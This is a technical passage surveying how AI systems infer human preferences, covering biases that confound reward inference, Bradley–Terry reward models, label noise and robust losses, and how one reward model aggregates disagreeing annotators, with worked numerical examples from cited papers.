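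In the worst cases, the person's route was the worst one in the robot's set of routes. In one example, the person disliked lava and long journeys but had only two poor routes to choose from. The robot's set contained shorter routes with less lava, so the most probable reward in its posterior favoured lava and long journeys.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards assuming a large choice set, which makes this type of error less likely. In their peanut example, though, the robot goes wrong by including a pack that the shopper never noticed. A large set protects the inference only if it also contains options that the person considered and rejected as worse.

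In a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, because people often take "goal" to mean the end. The robot wrongly assumed that the person had also considered a route that avoided the lava without reaching the goal, and inferred that the person had rejected it. This one assumption produced a regret of 0.67.

### Biases that reveal preferences

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that a bias can make a person's wishes easier to infer, provided the model includes it. They simulated a driver merging into traffic, with four possible rewards that weighted speed differently. A driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four. A driver who planned only three or five steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they valued speed highly enough and merged otherwise, so the choice revealed something about what they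 wanted.

| Planning horizon | Average log loss on the true reward |
|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.69 |
| 5 steps | 0.82 |
| 7 steps | 1.38 |
| Guessing among the four rewards | 1.39 |

The advantage disappears if the robot assumes a biased person is Boltzmann-rational. Chan and colleagues found that this could leave the robot with a worse estimate than it had before seeing any behaviour. In one grid, a short-sighted person went for a small nearby reward because a larger one was beyond their planning horizon. Using the Boltzmann model, the robot inferred that the nearby reward was worth almost as much as the larger one.

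A model with the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often did much better than the Boltzmann model. So did a model that represented short-sightedness as heavy discounting when the person actually planned a fixed number of steps ahead. Chan and colleagues used simulations because they couldn't know real people's true rewards. In practice, a researcher would find it just as hard to establish which bias to model.

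### Separating bias from preference

One remedy is to fit the rationality level $\beta$ as well as the reward. But in the choice between A and B, the data determine only the product of $\beta$ and the gap. A gap of 5 with a $\beta$ of 0.28 predicts the same 20% as a gap of 1.39 with a $\beta$ of 1. A researcher can tell these apart only with choices whose true gaps are already known, and only if people are as rational in those choices as in the one between A and B.

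*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) suggests a prior on $\beta$ instead. If values lie between 0 and 1 and people err between 0.1% and 5% of the time, $\beta$ should be roughly between 3 and 7. But if a habit makes someone take B 20% of the time, we would then infer that A is worth only 0.2 to 0.46 more than B, even if it is worth a full point more.

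Letting $\beta$ vary from one judgement to the next is more flexible. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) does this to give less weight to comparisons that probably reflect a bias. Setting $\beta$ to 0.28 for the habitual choices would recover the true gap of 5. But the method requires some way to identify the suspect choices, and no positive $\beta$ can correct the inference about someone who always takes B.

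A second remedy is to model the bias. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* describes a mixture in which a person makes some choices by habit and the rest by a noisy comparison of values. If a researcher has to estimate both the habit and the values from the same choices, many combinations fit equally well. Each combination in the table below predicts that the person takes B exactly 20% of the time.

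| Share of choices made by habit | Habitual option | Implied gap in favour of A |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.39 |
| 10% | B | 2.08 |
| 19.5% | B | 5.00 |
| 70% | A | −0.69 |

In the last row, the person prefers B and takes A mostly out of habit. More records of the same choice would not help distinguish the four explanations, because they all have the same likelihood.

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either. According to Skalse and Abate, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that looking for the simplest combination of reward and behavioural model is not enough to learn both from a single data set. Given a choice between A and B, a person who prefers A but always picks the option they like less behaves exactly like one who prefers B and always picks the option they like more, and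 neither description is much more complicated than the other.

In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases with a neural network from demonstrations of similar tasks, and concluded that this was difficult without prior knowledge of the biases. Chan and colleagues report that the method improved very little on assuming Boltzmann-rationality, which Shah and colleagues attributed to the network's brittleness. Even a perfect network would need outside information to choose between the rows of the table, such as the person's own account of what they wanted or their behaviour after the habit was broken.

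A third remedy keeps a posterior, a probability for each possible reward, instead of a single best estimate. This helps when there is little evidence. In the example with the single action of 0.99, the Boltzmann model favours a $\theta$ near 1 over a $\theta$ near 0 by only 2.7 to 1, so a cautious assistant would keep both possibilities open. But the posterior still uses the same likelihood, so with more data it concentrates on a wrong reward. After a thousand choices with 20% Bs, its 95% interval for the gap runs from about 1.2 to 1.5. If the only candidates are gaps of 5 and −5, equally likely at first, the posterior's log loss on the true gap starts at 0.69. One choice by the person who has mixed up A and B raises it to 5, and ten choices raise it to 50.

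Watching people as they learn can sometimes help when they have false beliefs, because someone who keeps getting the wrong option will eventually switch. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people whose average loss compared with the best policy shrinks to zero. Their behaviour reveals which action they like best in each situation, but generally not how they rank the others. To infer how strong the preferences are, the paper again has to assume something like Boltzmann-rationality.

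## Reward models and nearly unanimous comparisons

A developer can learn what people want by showing them two outputs and asking which is better, instead of inferring it from their actions. A reward model is trained on their choices to score any output, including those nobody has compared. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari players this way. Contractors compared video clips one to two seconds long, a neural network learned from these comparisons to score clips, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trained the agent to earn high scores. For chatbots, the reward model is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs one number for each answer.

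### The Bradley–Terry model

Let $r_i$ be the score of output $i$. The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that a rater prefers $i$ to $j$ as

$$P(i\succ j)=\frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}}=\sigma(r_i-r_j),\qquad \sigma(g)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}.$$

The gap between two scores is therefore the log-odds of the preference. A gap of 2.2 means that 90% of raters prefer $i$, a gap of 4.6 means 99%, and a gap of 6.9 means 99.9%. The log loss on a comparison is $-\log\sigma(g)$, where $g$ is the recorded winner's score minus the loser's. If 90 of 100 raters prefer A to B, the total loss is lowest at a gap of $\ln(90/10)$, or 2.2.

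If all 100 raters prefer A, no finite reward gap minimizes the loss, because widening the gap always reduces it. The total loss is 1.0 nats at a gap of 4.6, 0.1 at 6.9 and 0.01 at 9.2. The same is true of the person who mixed up two options and always took the wrong one, since no finite gap fits those choices best either.

Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, explain when score gaps have finite estimates with more than two items, using a condition that Ford found in 1957. The condition represents each comparison as an arrow from the winner to the loser. All the gaps have finite estimates if and only if the arrows lead, directly or through other items, from every item to every other. If they lead from A to B but not back, the fitted probability that A beats B is 1. If they lead in neither direction, the data don't determine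 that probability. The gap between A and B can therefore be finite even if A always beats B. For example, if B once beat C and C once beat A, the arrows lead from B back to A.

Chatbot data rarely contain such loops, because raters often see only two answers to a prompt and compare them once. If every answer had its own free score, the estimated gap between each winner and loser would be infinite. A neural network computes all the scores from the same parameters, so the comparisons constrain one another, but this makes the estimates finite only if the comparisons conflict. Suppose some setting of the final layer's weights ranks every recorded winner above its loser. Doubling those weights doubles every gap and lowers the loss, so no finite estimate exists. A network large enough to fit all its training comparisons has such weights.

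### What early stopping and regularisation decide

In practice, training stops before the gaps become enormous. Suppose the gap $g$ between two unanimously ranked answers starts at 0 and grows at a rate equal to the size of the loss's slope, $1-\sigma(g)$. The gap is 2.2 after 10 units of training, 4.6 after 100 and 6.9 after 1,000. At these three points, the model predicts that 90%, 99% and 99.9% of raters prefer the winner. The raters were unanimous throughout, so the percentages differ only because of how long training lasted.

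A penalty on large scores has a similar effect. With ten unanimous raters and a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}g^2$ added to the total loss, the loss is lowest at a gap of 1.6 if $\lambda$ is 1 and 5.2 if $\lambda$ is 0.01. Christiano and colleagues adjusted such a penalty until the loss on held-out comparisons was between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. This is a sensible way to avoid overfitting, but it applies the same penalty strength to all pairs, whether the raters were nearly or completely unanimous.

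*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) illustrates the harm an infinite gap can do with an example of three options whose true scores are 1, 0 and 0. Raters compare the first option with the second 1,000 times but with the third only once. The third option has a 27% chance of winning that comparison, in which case maximum likelihood scores it infinitely far above the first. An agent that maximises the fitted score would then always pick the third option.

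Stopping training early reduces this risk because the single comparison supplies only a thousandth of the training signal, so its gap has hardly moved by the time the gap for the frequent pair has settled. This may help explain why a reward model's loss on new comparisons can rise after one pass through the data, a finding that Zhu, Jordan and Jiao cite from Ouyang and colleagues (2022). Zhu, Jordan and Jiao propose updating the labels as well as the model. After each pass, they replace the recorded labels with softer ones based on the model's predictions. Pairs with many comparisons still shape the scores, but rare comparisons have little effect, even if they are correct.

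### Sensitivity near 0 and 1

Reward models also have to compare outputs that raters have never seen side by side. In the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap between $i$ and $j$ is the gap between $i$ and $k$ plus the gap between $k$ and $j$, so the odds multiply. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024) point out in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* that this makes some predictions very sensitive to small changes in the probabilities they are based on, as in their example where $k$ beats $j$ only 2% of the time.

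| P(i over k) | Odds | Implied P(i over j) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9801 | 49 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 99 to 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.9999 | 9,999 to 1 | 0.995 |

(The paper prints 0.96 for the last case, but its own formula gives 0.995.) Near 0.99, a small change in the first probability changes the implied one by about 22 times as much:

$$\frac{\partial P_{ij}}{\partial P_{ik}}=\frac{P_{ij}(1-P_{ij})}{P_{ik}(1-P_{ik})}.$$

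The ratio is largest when the known preference is nearly unanimous and the implied one is close to even. The two conditions rarely occur together by chance. If the two known probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the ratio would exceed 10 in only 0.3% of cases.

The first probability's score gap rises from 3.9 in the top row to 9.2 in the bottom row, and the implied gap changes by the same 5.3, so nothing is amplified on this scale. Large gaps are, however, hard to estimate from data. If the true rate is 99%, a hundred comparisons have a 37% chance of containing no upsets, and the estimated gap is then infinite.

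Xu and Kankanhalli also show that the probabilities of whole rankings of three or more outputs have smaller sensitive regions, and suggest collecting such rankings despite the cost. But those probabilities come from the same score gaps, so smaller regions don't by themselves mean more accurate scores.

### Tests on language models

To see whether trained models behave this way, Xu and Kankanhalli invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds. The first animal was preferred to the second in 99% of the training examples that compared them, and the researchers varied how often the second was preferred to the third, from 0 to 100%. No example compared the first with the third. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each data set with direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits a language model to comparisons without a separate reward model. They then asked each trained model 200 times to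 choose between the first animal and the third.

Small changes in the data sometimes moved Llama's preference from near 0 to near 1, and Zephyr-7B showed similar jumps. Llama's preferences changed more gradually when the first animal won only half of its comparisons with the second. Some jumps occurred outside the regions where the formula predicts them. Xu and Kankanhalli tentatively attribute these to the models' existing biases and to difficulties in training.

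They also ran two public reward models on 8,552 pairs of answers from a test set by Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. The table counts the pairs by the probability each model gave to the answer the rater chose.

| Probability of the rater's choice | Nemotron 70B | DeBERTa v3 large |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 1,184 | 22 |
| 5% to 10% | 363 | 62 |
| 10% to 90% | 3,636 | 7,037 |
| 90% to 99% | 1,574 | 1,264 |
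| 99% or more | 1,795 | 167 |

Extreme predictions are common from Nemotron and rare from DeBERTa on the same comparisons, so they are weak evidence of how unanimous people are. Nemotron was at least 90% confident in 4,916 pairs, and the rater disagreed with it in 31% of them. DeBERTa was that confident in 1,515 pairs, and the rater disagreed in 5.5%. On these data, many of Nemotron's large reward gaps are too large, though some of the disagreement may arise because its training data came from different raters with different instructions.

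In a final example, a user asks for a poison that would make someone ill. Nemotron gave a 95% probability that a refusal asking why the user wanted to know would be preferred to a short, harmful reply. Adding a hesitant sentence to the refusal lowered this to 44%. The error is worrying, but Xu and Kankanhalli wrote the replies to produce it, and one constructed case doesn't show how often deployed reward models fail like this. It also doesn't show that the Bradley–Terry formula was responsible. Nemotron scores each reply separately, and the extra sentence lowered the refusal's score by about 3.3. The formula converts that drop into a change in probability but doesn't explain why the score fell.

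### A wrongly labelled comparison

As in other softmax models, the gradient of the loss with respect to the score gap has a magnitude of one minus the probability the model gave the label. This is 0.999 for a label given 0.1%, 0.5 for one given 50% and 0.001 for one given 99.9%. The gradient from a wrong label is therefore bounded, but it approaches its maximum of one as the label becomes less probable under the model.

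One wrong label in a thousand does limited damage to a pair with many comparisons. The fitted gap settles at 6.9, where the 999 correct labels, each with a gradient of about 0.001, balance the wrong one. More frequent random errors compress the scores. If 10% of labels are flipped at random, a true gap of 5 shrinks to 2.1 and a true gap of 1 to 0.78. A quality that should count five times as much as another then appears to count less than three times as much. The ranking stays correct as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped at random.

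Systematic errors can reverse the ranking. If 60% of raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a plain correct one, the fitted reward gap is 0.41 in favour of the wrong answer. Hiring more raters of the same kind makes that estimate more precise but doesn't correct the ranking.

Christiano and colleagues assumed that people respond at random 10% of the time, because a rater's chance of a mistake does not vanish when the reward gap $g$ becomes extreme. The predicted probability is then $0.05+0.9\,\sigma(g)$. Models of perception include similar lapse terms. When $\sigma(g)$ gives the observed choice a probability of 0.1%, this change reduces the pull on $g$, the gradient of the log-likelihood, from 0.999 to 0.018. The standard loss for chatbot reward models, as *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives it, has no lapse term.

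### Label smoothing and noise-corrected losses

*Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) discusses three losses for data in which each label is flipped with the same probability $\varepsilon$. The ordinary loss is $\ell(g) = -\log\sigma(g)$.

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Label smoothing:}\quad & (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(g)+\varepsilon\,\ell(-g)\\
\text{Noisy-label likelihood:}\quad & -\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(g)+\varepsilon\,\sigma(-g)\big]\\
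\text{Noise-corrected loss:}\quad & \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(g)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-g)}{1-2\varepsilon}
\end{aligned}$$

Label smoothing treats each recorded label as only partly true. It gives unanimous pairs a finite score gap, 2.2 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, but it compresses the scores further when the data already contain flipped labels.

The noisy-label likelihood generalises the lapse term that Christiano and colleagues used, which corresponds to an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05. Its expected value differs from the loss on clean labels, as Ray Chowdhury and colleagues object. This is not a reason to reject it, because maximising it still recovers the true gap as the data grow if the assumed flip rate is right.

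Their own proposal, the noise-corrected loss, equals the clean loss on average. It adds $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ to the pull of every label, including the wrong ones, which are outweighed by the correct majority. This correction increases the variance. By their bounds, reaching a given accuracy takes about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many comparisons, or 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10% and 25 times at 40%. On unanimous pairs, the pull never falls below $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, so the gap grows in proportion to training time instead of slowing down, and early stopping matters even more.

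Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested the losses on the task of writing positive film reviews, using a sentiment classifier to supply the true reward. They kept only pairs with a clear winner and flipped 40% of the labels at random. The table gives the average reward after training.

| Method | Clean labels, log loss | Flipped, log loss | Flipped, label smoothing | Flipped, noise-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
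| Reward model and reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |

The correction worked well, but the experiment created exactly the kind of error that the correction assumes. With real raters, a developer has to choose $\varepsilon$. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues suggest using cross-validation. But if 80% of raters pick A over B, the developer can't infer the flip rate from that comparison alone, just as a person's choices between A and B were not enough to separate habit from preference.

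### Outlier terms for individual pairs

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, drop the assumption of a common flip rate. They give each comparison its own correction $\delta_i$ and penalise its size, so that most corrections stay at zero:

$$-\log\sigma(g_i+\delta_i)+\lambda\,|\delta_i|,\qquad \delta_i=\max\!\big(\log(1/\lambda-1)-g_i,\;0\big).$$

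The expression on the right is the best correction for the current scores, so finding it takes almost no computation. The correction limits each label's pull to $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.6$, for instance, a label gets a positive correction if the model gives it a probability below 40%, and its pull is then 0.6 however low that probability is.

Bukharin and colleagues prove that the scores converge at the usual rate if there are no more corrupted labels than scores. However, the theorem's penalty is equivalent to a $\lambda$ of 1 for each pair. Increasing $\delta_i$ always lowers the log loss by less than the increase, so at this penalty every correction $\delta_i$ is zero. The theorem therefore describes ordinary maximum likelihood with bounded scores. It usefully shows how well that method tolerates a few wrong labels, but it gives no reason to prefer outlier terms.

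Evidence for outlier terms must come from the experiments. Bukharin and colleagues used three simulated robots, generating labels from the true reward and corrupting them in several ways. The scores below are average returns as a share of the return achieved by training on the true reward.

| Corruption | Robot | Log loss | Outlier terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, more likely for close pairs | Ant | 0.67 | 0.85 |
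| Random, more likely for close pairs | Hopper | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| The clearest 6% of pairs reversed | HalfCheetah | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| The clearest quarter of pairs reversed | HalfCheetah | 0.09 | 0.21 |

Outlier terms did better than ordinary log loss in nearly every condition, though results varied widely between runs. Reversing the clearest quarter of the pairs made both methods fail. Oddly, some of the largest gains came with random corruption, where the data still follow the Bradley–Terry model but with all the reward gaps scaled down. The assumption behind ordinary log loss already holds there, so the gain must come from something other than recognising errors, perhaps a milder form of regularisation.

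Bukharin and colleagues then applied the method to DPO on two human data sets without adding errors, using Claude 3 Sonnet as the judge. The share of answers that beat the starting model's rose from 59.9% to 64.1% on dialogue and from 57.7% to 62.1% on summaries. With 800 test prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the gains are only suggestive. Training once, filtering out pairs by the fitted gap and training again did slightly better on summaries, at 62.6%, but worse on dialogue, at 55.1%, and required twice as much training.

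### Errors and sincere minority judgements

Two further methods discount implausible labels more severely. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) fits the model to the fixed-size subset of comparisons it can make most probable and drops the rest, much like loss truncation for headlines. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) uses losses for which $\ell(g)+\ell(-g)$ is constant, such as $1-\sigma(g)$. With these losses, randomly flipped labels don't change which ranking is best, but the fitted reward gaps no longer measure how many people hold a preference.

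The table shows how most of these methods handle an implausible label and what result they give when 95% of raters choose A and 5% choose B.

| Loss | Pull of a label at 0.1% | Pull of a label at 50% | Fitted share for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.999 | 0.50 | 95% |
| Label smoothing, $\varepsilon=0.1$ | 0.899 | 0.40 | 86% |
| Noisy-label likelihood, $\varepsilon=0.1$ | 0.008 | 0.40 | 100% |
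| Noise-corrected, $\varepsilon=0.1$ | 1.124 | 0.63 | 100% |
| Outlier terms, $\lambda=0.6$ | 0.600 | 0.50 | 97% |
| Symmetric, $1-\sigma(g)$ | 0.001 | 0.25 | 100% |

The right answer is 100% if the choices of B were mistakes, but log loss gives the right answer if one person in twenty really prefers B. In that case, three of the methods have erased that preference, and dropping the worst-fitting tenth of the comparisons would erase it too. None of the methods can distinguish the two cases, because each uses only the recorded label and the model's scores, which are the same in both.

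Bukharin and colleagues offer some evidence that their corrections find real errors. The method flagged 1.2% of the dialogue comparisons and 10.8% of the summary comparisons, and Claude 3's choices matched the raters' less often on flagged pairs than on others. That would also happen if the raters of the flagged pairs sincerely held views to which both models assign low probability.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* changes the reward model's output instead of its loss. The model gives each answer a probability for every rating on a fixed scale, so the gap between two ratings can't exceed the length of the scale, and the distribution for an answer that people either love or hate can have two peaks. The main benefit is that a rare label can add a small second peak, whereas in a model with one score per answer it would pull that score down. However, the distribution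 doesn't show whether the second peak came from a mistake.

### Measurements of label noise

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested how well reward models tolerate noise by replacing half of the training labels with random ones. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model prefers the better answer, fell from 84.3% to 75.7%. It fell to 53.2% when all the labels were random. These results are consistent with the theory that random errors compress the scores but mostly preserve the ranking. However, accuracy measures only the ranking, so it doesn't show whether the scores were compressed.

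*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compared human labels with the programmed reward in two data sets for a simulated robot hand. The labels contradicted the reward in 60% of comparisons in one data set and 55% in the other. The paper calls this noise, but purely random labels would contradict the reward only half the time, so the raters may have been judging something that the reward does not measure. If the programmed reward is treated as correct, any correction that assumes a flip rate below one half would fail on these data. There may be much less to correct if the labels are judged against the raters' own aims.

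*Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a benchmark of methods for cleaning preference data, faces the same problem. Because no record exists of which labels are wrong, it judges each cleaning method by how well the resulting models perform. It finds that effectiveness varies with the data set, the model and the training method, and suggests building a collection in which people have verified some of the labels. For matters of taste, a developer could ask the same rater again. Someone who slips at random on 5% of comparisons would slip twice on the same pair for only about one pair in 400, while a sincere preference should usually recur. But a rater who had misunderstood the question would probably repeat the mistake too.

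## One reward model for annotators who disagree

Some raters disagree with the majority because they want something else, not because they made a mistake. With only two answers, log loss preserves their share, as its mass-covering behaviour would suggest. If 60% of raters prefer A to B, the fitted score gap correctly predicts a 60:40 split.

The gap between the two scores is the same whether every annotator finds the answers nearly equal and picks A 60% of the time, or 60% of annotators firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B. Reinforcement learning then searches for the answer with the highest score. Unless something prevents it, the chatbot learns to give A every time, and in the second case the 40% who prefer B never get it.

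### Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out how maximum likelihood combines the preferences of such raters. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or which instructions they received. They proved that, with hidden context, the Bradley–Terry model ranks options by Borda count. Borda count is a voting rule that scores each option by the share of people who prefer it to another option, averaged over the other options.

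The proof is short. Let $p(a,c)$ be the share of people who prefer $a$ to $c$. At the minimum of the loss, the slope with respect to every score is zero, so for each option $a$

$$\sum_{c\neq a}\sigma(r_a-r_c)=\sum_{c\neq a}p(a,c).$$

The right-hand side is $a$'s Borda count times the number of other options. If $a$'s score were no higher than $b$'s, the sum of its predicted win rates on the left would be no higher than $b$'s, and neither would its Borda count. So the option with the higher Borda count gets the higher score.

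The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a score for each option that can be set independently. Adding a squared penalty on the scores doesn't change the ranking. Chatbot training meets none of the theorem's assumptions exactly. A network computes all its scores from shared parameters, and raters compare whichever answers a model generated. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while the possible answers form a vast space and the model changes as data come in.

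### Three options and two groups

Suppose 60% of raters rank three options A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Everyone always picks the option they rank higher, and raters compare each pair equally often.

| Comparison | True share | Share under the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The Borda counts are 0.6 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.2 for C, so B gets the highest score, although a majority prefers A to each of the others. The model therefore wrongly predicts that most people prefer B to A. No three scores can reproduce the true shares, so log loss may not preserve them when there are more than two options.

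Whether B is a good choice depends on how strongly people feel. Suppose A is worth 10 to the larger group and 0 to the smaller one, C is worth 0 to the larger group and 1 to the smaller one, and B is worth the same to everyone. If B is worth 8, its average utility is 8 and A's is 6, so Borda count's choice of B is a good compromise. If B is worth 2, A's average is three times B's. People rank the options the same way in both cases, so no method that uses only comparisons can tell the cases apart. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this limit in general.

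The result also depends on details that seem irrelevant. Without C, A beats B by 60 to 40, so adding C, which everyone considers worse than B, makes B the winner. If raters compared A with B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs, A would win again. The larger group could also make A win by falsely claiming to prefer C to B, which would cut B's Borda count to 0.4. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) describes a partial fix by Procaccia and colleagues, who reweighted the Bradley–Terry loss to make it robust to near-copies of an option.

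An option's Borda count equals its average percentile in people's own rankings, so it ignores how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the harm this can cause with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. The students who need the grant lose far more than the others gain. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that giving extra weight to whoever feels most strongly can also be dangerous. They also prove that Borda count ranks options by average utility if people's hidden differences act like independent random noise with the same distribution for every option. Fitting one reward model is therefore much safer when tastes vary randomly than when groups want opposite things.

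Real raters are less consistent than those in the example, which helps a method infer how strongly they feel, because people choose more consistently when they care more. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each person follows their own Bradley–Terry model, with utilities between 0 and 1 multiplied by $\beta$. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. If each person provides one comparison, no method can have a distortion below about $\beta/2$. At a $\beta$ of 5, where people pick an option worth 1 over one worth 0 in 99.3% of comparisons, no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the best achievable average utility.

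For large $\beta$, the distortion of maximum likelihood followed by reinforcement learning is at least about $\beta$. It can grow exponentially, or have no limit, when the chatbot has to stay close to its starting point. Nash learning, which looks for the policy that does best against its strongest rival, achieves the minimum distortion of about $\beta/2$. In the three-option example, Nash learning would always choose A, which the 40% rank last, so a method with a good guarantee for the average can still give a minority its last choice.

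### Helpfulness, harmlessness and jailbreaks

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their theory on a data set from Anthropic in which some raters had picked the more helpful and honest answer and others the less harmful one. In the original data, a model could predict the criterion from the prompt. To hide the criterion, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons by the opposite one. They trained reward models based on Llama 2 7B and tested them on 187 pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a chatbot.

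Their remedy, distributional preference learning, predicts a distribution of scores for each answer. One version uses a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, and the other gives a probability to each of ten fixed score levels. Training is still by maximum likelihood. For the normal version, the loss when $a$ beats $b$ is

$$-\log\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right),$$

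where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A developer can then rank answers by their 1st percentile instead of their mean, which penalises answers that some raters would strongly dislike.

| Training labels | Ranking by | Harmful answer ranked higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | Single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
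| Both | Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both | Normal, mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Both | Normal, 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Both | Ten levels, mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both | Ten levels, 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from ranking answers by the 1st percentile of the learned distribution, since ranking by its mean did worse than an ordinary score. With ten levels, using the 1st percentile reduced the failures from 47 pairs to 25 but lowered helpfulness accuracy by two points. The normal version failed on only nine fewer pairs, which could be chance. The researchers did not train a chatbot on these scores, so the test covers only how reward models rank answers. The relabelling also made the conflict harder to resolve than it was in the original data.

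The distributions also helped detect disagreement. In the normal version, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness labels and 77% for harmlessness labels, but 53% for the mixture. A developer could look for such a drop without knowing which instructions each rater followed.

A model with several score levels can match all three shares in the three-option example exactly. It gives A a 60% chance of being at the top level and a 40% chance of being at the bottom, and places B and C in between, with B above C. B then has the highest 1st percentile. But the predicted comparisons would be the same whether B were just below the top or just above C. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) addresses a similar ambiguity in the version with normal distributions by adding coarse labels such as "good", "normal" and "bad".

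### Two axioms that Bradley–Terry estimation can violate

In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), Ge, Halpern and colleagues judge reward models by requirements from voting theory. Pareto optimality requires the model to rank one answer above another if every rater prefers the first. Pairwise majority consistency requires the model to produce a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair of answers, if such a ranking exists and the model can express it. Borda count satisfies Pareto optimality but not pairwise majority consistency, since it puts B above A in the example even though most raters prefer A. Ge and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry estimation can violate both requirements when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, as it is when a developer trains only a network's last layer.

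A version of their proof uses answers a, b and c, which have 2, 1 and 0 units of one feature and 1, 1 and 0 units of another. Of the raters, 60% like both features equally, while 40% dislike the first and ignore the second. The best-fitting scores are about 0.54, 0.27 and 0, so the first feature gets a weight of 0.27 and the second gets none. Each answer is then given a near-copy with very slightly less of the first feature, and c's copy also gets enough of the second that the 60% prefer it to c. The other 40% prefer it too, but the model ranks it lower. The two answers are so similar that correcting their order would hardly reduce the loss, while changing the weights would worsen the fit on the other pairs.

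Convex losses other than log loss have the same problem. It comes from the limited score function. If each answer can have its own score, independent of the others, Bradley–Terry estimation is Pareto optimal when all pairs have equal numbers of comparisons. Ge and colleagues propose a rule that satisfies both axioms. It considers only rankings that the features can express and that respect every unanimous preference. Among these, it chooses one whose top answer wins the most head-to-head majorities, then fills each lower place the same way. They present the rule as a theoretical result and don't claim that it outperforms existing methods.

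Satisfying these axioms does not protect minorities either. In the three-option example, pairwise majority consistency requires A to come first. Ge and colleagues accept that maximum likelihood suits raters who make noisy estimates of a common truth, but object to using it where people have different values.

### Maximising the reward of the worst-off group

Protecting a minority directly requires an objective that accounts for groups. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) first show why log loss does not protect a minority. Minimising log loss on pooled comparisons minimises the forward KL from a mixture of the groups' preferences, weighted by group size, so the best fit is the mixture itself. If two groups always disagree about a pair and the larger has 90% of the raters, the mixture is 10 percentage points from the larger group's preference and 90 from the smaller group's.

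To measure the effect, they had GPT-4 play two groups of annotators with different preferences and trained a single reward model on varying proportions.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

When the majority outnumbered the minority ten to one, the model predicted the minority's choices less accurately than a coin toss would. Accuracy only records which side of 50% a prediction falls on, so training with log loss may have preserved the share of annotators who preferred each answer fairly well, even though the model ranked the majority's answer higher.

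MaxMin-RLHF learns a separate reward model for each group of annotators without group labels. It assigns each annotator to the reward model that makes their choices most probable, refits each model on its own annotators and repeats. Reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to maximise the reward of whichever group is currently worst off, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the three-option example this would select B, even when that lowers average utility from 6 to 2.

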